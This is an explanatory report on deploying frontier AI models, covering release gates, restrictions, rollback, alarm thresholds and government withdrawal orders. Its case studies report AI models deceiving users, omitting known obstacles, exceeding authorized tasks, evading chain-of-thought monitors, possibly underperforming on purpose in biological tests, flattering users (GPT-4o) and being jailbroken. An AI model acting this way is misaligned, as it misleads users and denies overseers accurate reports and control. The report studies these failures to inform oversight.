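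For this to work as a gate, a reviewer who did not write the argument must accept every claim that the conclusion depends on before the next stage begins. The format exposes gaps that a list of test scores can hide. In the example above, a reviewer would see that the clean record covers only ordinary users, and that the claim about attackers depends entirely on the hired testers' work. If the testers had only two days and were not allowed to share methods, the reviewer can reject that claim and block the next stage. The case must also include its assumptions, so the developer knows which later findings would invalidate it, such as a jump in the share of users who attempt misuse.

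The main objection is that the developer usually writes the safety case and wants it to succeed. A skilled author can build a persuasive argument around whatever evidence is available, and the case can't list kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. It helps to require the author to include the best evidence against the claim, and to have a reviewer whose pay does not depend on the launch. Even then, a safety case is only as strong as the tests it relies on. Its advantage over a test score alone is that someone has to explain in writing why the score justifies this particular release.

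### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to the user.

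OpenAI put the test gate ahead of the planned date. This was a real sacrifice, because the decision came just before its developer conference, where it has often shown new products. However, Jain's statement gave no number for the passing threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

On 17 November, 50 days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers had access from the first day. The general model therefore had no limited outside stage, as GPT-6 Astra had at its launch, and the decision to release it rested on internal use and pre-release tests. Only the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests still required further approval, in Daybreak Red.

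OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and "blocker deception", which corresponds to the faults in reporting. Infobae and the blogger thezvi (in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) relay its main findings.

| What OpenAI examined | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine | Ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts | Up from 31.5% |
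| Alignment, meaning whether the model acts as intended | Similar on most evaluations | About level |
| Honest reporting of its work | More likely to omit obstacles it knew about | Worse |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Weaker in early tests; OpenAI then adjusted what the model refuses | Worse before the adjustment |
| Awareness of being tested | More signs of it | Less favourable for testing |
| Monitoring of its chain of thought | Better at evading monitors in some tests | Worse |

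OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyber capability and High for biological and chemical capability. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems. Before widening the model's use among its own staff, OpenAI tested its behaviour, isolated its research systems more strictly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. It also tightened the default limits on cyber requests. OpenAI says this made both new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

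The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. No model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for cyber capability, but thezvi read Irregular's results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

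The biological results conflict more sharply. OpenAI's high-level tests showed slight declines, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, which would undermine the gate. The results could also differ because the tests measured different skills, and the published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

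The results on honest reporting are the hardest to reconcile with September's decision. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it described its own work. It then released GPT-6.2 even though that model left obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI said it was still investigating why. One reasonable explanation is that the fault was much smaller than in GPT-6.1. Another is that OpenAI cared more about unauthorised actions, on which GPT-6.2 did about as well as the model already on sale. Scores for both models on the same tests, beside a pass mark set in advance, would show whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard.

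Comparison with the previous model is also a weak test on its own. If each release is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, small declines can add up to a model that nobody would have approved in one step. Thezvi adds that a model may have become worse even if its scores stay level, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to move to the next stage. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and that Anthropic's stock-market debut was days away. A pass mark fixed in advance would help a company resist this kind of pressure, though the pressure alone doesn't show that OpenAI's decision was wrong.

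### The US executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that creates an approval-like step outside the company. The order requires federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework for developers. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer can use the framework to find out whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose trusted partners for early access.

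The definition is based only on cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. Keeping the tests classified makes it harder to train a model to pass them, but also makes it harder for a developer to predict whether its next model will be covered.

Lawyers and reporters disagree about when the 30 days fall. Taft places them before release to trusted partners, while King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* and NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) place them before public release. A developer that plans a 30-day partner stage could run it alongside the review if the review only had to precede public release, but would need 60 days if the review had to precede release to partners. NTD also quotes the order's conditions on government access, which include confidentiality, cybersecurity and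 protection of intellectual property.

The order cites national security as the reason for coordinated action, and King & Spalding link the order to growing attention to frontier models' cyberattack capabilities. Early access would let agencies measure those capabilities, and help defenders prepare, before attackers can use the model. The White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models, which it said would chill free speech and innovation. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

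Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

Even a voluntary review can affect a release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their schedules. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that businesses relying on these models could wait longer for new capabilities.

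OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical for cyber capability. That summer, it gave the model to about 20 approved customers before opening it to everyone on 9 July. The public release came before the government's framework was due. Agencies had 60 days from the order's signing to act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Their deadline was therefore 1 August.

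Limiting access to 20 customers lets an approver closely control who has the model, but it produces little evidence about rare failures. If, hypothetically, each customer ran 1,000 tasks a day for two weeks without incident, the record would cover 280,000 tasks. If use then grew to 10 million tasks a day, about 107 harmful events a day would still be possible.

### When the reviewer stays silent

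An approval gate needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. Under deemed approval, the developer may proceed, while under deemed refusal it must wait until the reviewer decides or a court intervenes. US drug law uses both approaches. A company may generally begin a first clinical trial 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application unless the agency objects, but it can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it.

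Deemed approval protects developers from an understaffed or obstructive office. But it lets models through with the least examination when the office is busiest, and a developer could exploit this by sending thousands of pages in the final week. Deemed refusal keeps an unexamined model away from the public but lets a reviewer block a release without giving reasons. It also favours companies whose older models are already on sale.

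Whether deemed approval or deemed refusal is the better default depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *q* be the chance that an unreviewed model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *D* the harm from delaying a safe one. Refusal has the lower expected harm when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*D*. If one unreviewed model in 100 is dangerous, refusal is better when *H* is more than 99 times *D*. *H* is usually smaller for a modest extension of hosted access, because the host can withdraw the model, so deemed approval may be acceptable there. Publishing the same model's weights makes *H* much larger, which favours deemed refusal.

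As a compromise, a missed review deadline could allow the developer to move to a smaller stage, such as admitting 1,000 more vetted users but not the public. To prevent gaming, the review period should start only when the file is complete, and the reviewer should have to give written reasons for any extension.

The June order needs neither default for its 30 days, because a developer doesn't need permission to release a model. Unless the developer has agreed to wait, an agency cannot use the framework to delay a release, whether it objects or stays silent. The government could still act by other means after release, as it did ten days later when it sent Anthropic the directive on Fable 5.

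## Restrictions short of shutdown

A developer that discovers a danger after release can often restrict who can use the model, or what they can do with it, without withdrawing it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible responses into five kinds: limits on users, limits on frequency of access, limits on abilities or features, limits on kinds of use, and shutdown. A developer can combine them, but only on a hosted model.

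### Limits on users and frequency

The narrowest measure is to block an account, an organisation or a network address. The block takes effect with the next request, so most of the delay comes from finding out whom to block. When the attackers are unknown, the developer can restrict access to customers on an allowlist. This is quick, but nearly everyone who loses access has done nothing wrong. It can also fail if attackers break into the listed accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, the developer withdraws the model completely for that reason.

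A developer can often see which business sent a request but not which person. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for API customers, describes the policy for its specialised cyber models. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation unless it attaches a separate identifier to each of its users. With identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. Without identifiers, a company with 5,000 employees on one connection could lose a week's access because of one employee. The attacker can open or steal another account, so the effectiveness of a block depends on the identity checks at sign-up.

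Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, outputs, users or applications. They help against harms that grow with volume, such as spam, but do little when a single answer can enable the harm, as with a recipe for a toxin. A developer that already counts requests can lower a cap within minutes. The lower cap restricts the heaviest users, many of them legitimate businesses, while an attacker can spread the work over several accounts. Under a hypothetical cap of 20 prompts an hour per account, someone with 50 accounts could still send 1,000 an hour.

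### Limits on abilities and purposes

A developer can switch off a feature such as fine-tuning or image editing, reduce how much text a model can consider at once, or filter its answers. A switch that already exists works within minutes. Retraining takes longer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common retraining technique, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability. Users try to get around these limits by rewording a request or splitting it into pieces that look harmless.

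The developer can also send risky requests to a weaker model. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes how OpenAI did this in Codex. Classifiers moved suspicious requests to GPT-5.2. If an account was flagged repeatedly, all its requests could be moved there until the user resolved the flags through a trusted-access programme or the measure expired. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* predicted that this would affect a very small portion of traffic, which on a large service can still mean many people. Vaughan found dozens of reported false alarms, many from ordinary development work.

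Limits on what a model may be used for usually start as a rule in the terms of service, such as a ban on applications where a failure could injure someone. A developer can publish the rule in a day, but enforcing it requires knowing what customers do, and a customer can lie. A developer can also use classifiers to infer a user's purpose from the text of a request, but classifiers make mistakes because a student and a competitor may ask for the same code. Limits on tools, such as web browsing, take effect faster because the host can refuse the model's requests to use them.

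When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards made answers less effective, without telling the user, if they detected requests aimed at developing frontier language models. After an outcry, Anthropic announced on 10 June, the day after launch, that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, relays Anthropic's estimate that the hidden version affected 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might now see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

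The hidden version of the safeguard harmed fewer people by mistake, but those people could not appeal or look for another tool. Anyone else who got a bad answer had reason to suspect that the safeguard had caused it. According to Constellation Research, when the visible version blocks a request, Claude reruns it on Opus 4.8 and labels the answer with that model's name.

### Grok's image tools in January 2026

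On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini generated by Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Users of his social network X then flooded Grok's public account with requests to undress people in photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, count more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimate that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million sexualised women, an average of about 200,000 for each day without a restriction.

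X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the next day that the separate Grok app still generated images without a subscription. The paywall greatly reduced the number of images on X and made users easier to identify, but anyone who paid could still use the feature. On 12 January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X.

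X restricted Grok's image-editing feature on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In a statement quoted by DW, the company said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing for all users, including paying ones. It also blocked the generation of such images on X in places where they are illegal.

A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and website continued to produce sexual content in private. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters sent prompts to Grok. Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to dev.ua.

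X took two weeks after the surge to restrict the harmful edits themselves, and then did so on only one route to the model. A faster response would have needed a switch that could turn off editing of photos of people on X, the website and the app at once. The switch would also have blocked harmless edits, but X could have used it for a few days while it built a filter that blocked undressing edits whatever the garment.

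### Rollback and tighter safeguards

A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. Its main advantage is that it can remove a fault before anyone understands the cause. But every user of the new version loses its improvements, including any repairs to its safeguards, so an old jailbreak may work again. Applications can also break, for example if their prompts are too long for the earlier version. If the earlier version has the same fault, the developer may have to withdraw several versions.

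The older model also has to be ready to run. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December. The company generally retires models two generations back to free computing power. It may keep the weights, but serving the model to millions of people again would take servers away from newer models.

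A developer can tighten safeguards while keeping the current version of a model by changing its filters or its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. New instructions can take effect within hours, while a new classifier needs training and testing. Most users keep access to the model, but tighter safeguards block harmless requests more often, as happened when Anthropic repaired Fable 5 after the June bypass. Attackers can then search for wording that the new filter misses.

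### What must exist before an incident

O'Brien and colleagues adapt a four-part response from cybersecurity. To prepare, the developer works out how its model could cause serious harm, sets triggers, decides who may act on them, and agrees on fallbacks with customers whose services people depend on. Contracts must allow sudden restrictions, because a promise of constant availability would pressure the developer to leave a dangerous model running.

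In the second part, monitoring and analysis, staff collect evidence from repeated tests, traffic, user reports and the news. They separate real incidents from false alarms and harmless events, such as authorised tests, then pass serious cases to someone with the power to act.

To respond, the developer alerts the relevant authorities, contains the harm and then repairs the cause. If a user is designing a pathogen, the developer can contain the incident by closing the account and repair the cause by retraining the model to refuse such requests. If the design has already spread, containment has failed, but the repair can still prevent another case. During recovery, the last stage, the developer tests the repair, restores service, informs customers and examines why its earlier checks missed the problem.

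Each restriction depends on different preparations:

| Measure | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Verified identities, an identifier for each end user, and an allowlist of essential customers |
| Limits on frequency | Request counts that link related accounts, and exemptions for essential services |
| Limits on abilities | A switch for each feature on every route to the model, and a weaker model to fall back on |
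| Limits on kinds of use | Terms that forbid the use, knowledge of customers' business, and control over the model's tools |
| Rollback | A stored earlier version, servers to run it, and tests for the fault in question |
| Tighter safeguards | Working filters, sample attacks and harmless requests to test them on, and a way to update every server |

Some of these preparations protect users as well as the public. With a reliable nationality check, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans in June.

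### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

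Before launch, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers' unease. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because people often like flattery, and that preference had also helped cause the problem in training.

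OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it on Friday. It watched early use for two days and concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

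The decision therefore took about two days, the first mitigation a few hours, and the rollback another day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), so the quick, partial measure mattered. One user reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It added sycophancy to its launch tests and planned, in some cases, an "alpha" phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

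OpenAI put some of these promises into practice when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that serves ChatGPT's free users, on 29 October 2026. The update was meant to make answers shorter and less flattering. OpenAI disclosed that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of its measures, though fewer than the model from August. According to Infobae, the error rates appeared only in a chart, without exact figures. The score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, also fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI disclosed the extra errors before users discovered them, but evidently did not consider them serious enough to block the launch.

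### When an alarm justifies acting

A trigger is an event or finding chosen in advance to start a restriction or a shutdown. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a measure would avert if it is, and *L* the loss that the measure would cause. The developer should act if *pH* is greater than *L*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *L*/*H*. For example, if a shutdown would avert a harm of 1,000 and cause a loss of 60, in invented units, it is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real is above 6%.

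As with the GPT-2 detector, the chance that an alarm is real can be far lower than the monitor's accuracy. Suppose a real incident occurs on one day in 1,000, and a monitor catches 90% of incidents but gives a false alarm on 1% of days without one. An alarm is then real only about 8% of the time. With the invented costs above, the developer should still act on it.

Suppose a feature restriction costs 5 units and prevents 600 of the 1,000 units of harm. It is worthwhile if the probability of that harm exceeds 5/600, or about 0.8%. The developer can therefore justify it on much weaker evidence than a shutdown would require. The table gives each measure's expected benefit minus its cost.

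| Chance that the alarm is real | Feature restriction | Shutdown | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −2 | −55 | Do nothing |
| 3% | 13 | −30 | Restrict |
| 10% | 55 | 40 | Restrict |
| 20% | 115 | 140 | Shut down |

At 10%, a shutdown is better than doing nothing, but the restriction is better still. The shutdown becomes the best choice only above about 14%, where its extra benefit, 400*p*, exceeds its extra cost of 55. When a good partial measure is available, staff need less evidence to act but more evidence to shut down. The measure also gives them time to investigate. O'Brien and colleagues don't calculate thresholds, but they also recommend a low one for gentle responses such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown.

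A restriction has to be effective as well as low-cost. If attackers can easily get around it and it averts only 50 units of harm, its threshold rises to 10%, higher than the shutdown's 6%. The developer therefore has to test how well a restriction works before relying on it.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Setting a threshold before an incident saves time and, like setting a pass mark before a launch, helps a company resist commercial pressure. It can also give junior staff the authority to act. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, and an automatic rule cuts off most users. The chief executive is asleep at the time, so the leader of the security team follows a written plan and shuts the model down.

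But the shutdown threshold depends on estimates that may be badly wrong. If the harm in the example were 100 instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 60%, and if it were 10,000, 0.6%. A developer that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm and wait too long. The losses from each option also change as more people come to depend on the model, so the developer has to keep revising its thresholds.

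Attackers who learn the threshold that triggers a restriction can stay just below it or spread their activity over weeks. If the trigger is very sensitive, repeated false alarms may lead staff to ignore alerts.

A fixed threshold also covers only what the developer measures, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend a manual trigger alongside the automatic ones. They cite Toyota's andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line call for a stop. OpenAI had no measure of flattery in April 2025, so no threshold on its existing tests would have stopped the GPT-4o update. A rule like Toyota's would have let the uneasy testers delay the launch until someone had tested for the behaviour that bothered them.

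## Who may order a withdrawal

A trigger works only if someone has the authority to act on it. OpenAI's managers decided to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025 without needing outside approval. A business partner, a regulator or a court can also end access to a model, on different grounds and at different speeds.

| Who decides | What they can order | What they must show | How fast | How others can challenge it |
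|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff and board | Any restriction or shutdown of a hosted model | Nothing beyond their own judgement, unless a contract or safety framework sets conditions | Minutes to hours | Customers can sue for breach of contract; the board can overrule managers |
| Contract partner, such as a cloud provider | Removal of the model from its own service | Whatever the contract requires | Hours, or the end of a notice period | Negotiation, arbitration or a contract claim |
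| Regulator | Whatever its statute allows, from a repair to a recall | The legal standard in that statute | Hours to months | Appeal to the agency or a court |
| Court | An injunction against the company, or the suspension of a regulator's order | Evidence that the law entitles the applicant to it | Days for a temporary order; months or years for a final one | Appeal to a higher court |

Managers can act fastest, but they lose revenue when they do, so the board needs the power to overrule a chief executive who waits too long. Amazon, as a reseller, could only have removed Fable 5 from its own service in June 2026. Instead, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took his researchers' findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). That led to an order that removed the model everywhere.

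A court acts only when someone sues. Before granting a preliminary injunction, US federal judges generally ask whether the applicant is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, then weigh the hardship to both sides and the public interest. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. Federal rules limit such an order to 14 days, but the judge can extend it once for the same length, or for longer if the other side agrees.

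### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Within days, Amazon's findings set off what Rasser describes as a 24-hour scramble in the government. An official told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). We Got This Covered, an entertainment site that relays Politico's reporting, quotes a White House official as saying officials begged Anthropic "for hours". Sources close to the company disputed this and described a 90-minute deadline.

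Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick late in the afternoon of Friday, 12 June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* describes a copy. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but gave no reason for the restriction. That evening Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

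Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes litigation technology, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which said that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Bove puts the number of partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

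The government lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the added classifier. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to reserve staff and computing power for joint research. It would also work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard. Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president's executive order had ruled out any mandatory approval of new models.

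### What the two sides disputed

The government made its case mainly through anonymous officials and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarises a post in which Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks also said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source familiar with the government's thinking, who said that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. On this account, Anthropic's response caused the order as much as the flaw did.

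Officials may have had another motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that they worried about access to Mythos from China. Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the concern.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order and found only minor results. On 30 June it added that in one case, which its first statement had left out, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models,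 including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

If those tests are sound, the demonstration gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they don't show whether a more skilled attacker could have taken the technique further. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, which issued the order, judged both the safeguards in place at the time of the order and the new ones "extraordinarily strong".

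Outsiders had little evidence they could check. According to Hoefer, one security researcher who had seen the underlying work called it defensive research. But the law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, says public reports provide a factual basis for the worry that foreign military intelligence services could use the models.

Critics also asked why the order covered only Anthropic. The Cato Institute argued that if the government considered such controls necessary, it should apply them to comparable models from other companies. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military use. But on 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's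 request, which suggests officials were worried about more than one company.

The government did not officially release either letter, but journalists obtained both. According to Rasser, it was still unclear by late July whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. Axios could not establish on 30 June which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. Anthropic described its new classifier that day, but because no condition for lifting the controls was published, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the classifier met one.

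### Why everyone lost access

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately and depended on whether each user was a foreign person, which Anthropic could not observe. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Blocking foreign network addresses would have left a French engineer in Texas connected and cut off an American in Paris.

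Business accounts made the problem harder. The National Law Review warned companies that the order could also cover foreign employees who reached the model indirectly, through internal tools or automated workflows. Anthropic would have needed each customer to check its own staff and contractors.

An imperfect check would have left the company exposed to the penalties in the letter. If 10 million foreign nationals had tried to use Fable 5 and a check had wrongly admitted one in 1,000, there would have been 10,000 possible violations. On a Friday evening, switching the models off was the safest way to comply.

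The order also fitted the reported danger poorly, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones. Limiting foreign access makes more sense if the government feared that China would copy the model. Export law licenses transfers to particular recipients, so it gave Commerce no obvious way to demand a repaired safeguard. The order even barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could exclude some of the researchers needed for the repair.

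### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. The department had sent such letters to Nvidia about chip exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Using one to cover every foreign person was new. The letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using that rule to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

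The main legal dispute is whether answering a question counts as an export. Giving someone the weights probably does, but a customer of a hosted model receives only answers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

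Commerce could reply in two ways. The first, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. The second is that access amounts to a slow transfer of the model, because a user can train a rival model on a large number of answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt both. The letter named the models but no particular outputs, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software even though experts can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Distillation would also be a better reason to cap suspicious bulk use than to ban every foreign user.

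Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" before the letter became public. Later analyses give more reason for doubt, but only a court could settle the question. Legion argued in its suit that the directive exceeded every statute that might support it. Such suits are harder than usual because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

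### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission a withdrawal power written for general-purpose models. The Commission exercises it through its AI Office, usually after gathering evidence:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider (the Act's word for the developer) to hand over documents and information.
2. If that is not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, with access through its interface or to its source code. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause serious harm across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
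3. Article 93 allows the AI Office to open a structured dialogue before the Commission requests any measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
4. Otherwise the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request one of three kinds of measure. It can ask the provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

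Despite the word "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply and recall as taking back or disabling what deployers already have. These definitions refer to AI systems, so the Commission would have to adapt them to models. The provider of a hosted model can do both by shutting off access, but the provider of an open-weight model could only stop supplying it, not fully recall the copies already downloaded.

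The wording sets an oddly low bar for withdrawal, the strongest measure. The Commission may request a reduction of risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. EU law's general principle of proportionality should partly make up for this, because it forbids a severe measure where a milder one would work.

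Article 94 gives providers clearer procedural rights than Anthropic had in June. These rights come from the EU's product safety rules. The authority must state its exact grounds, explain how to appeal, and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. If urgency makes that impossible, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly. But the Act doesn't require an emergency measure to expire, and the Commission could not use these powers until August 2026.

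### Emergency powers in China and the US states

China treats AI incidents as part of its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares that system with European and American rules. A national plan from February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Technical guidelines updated that September define ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases of incident management: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

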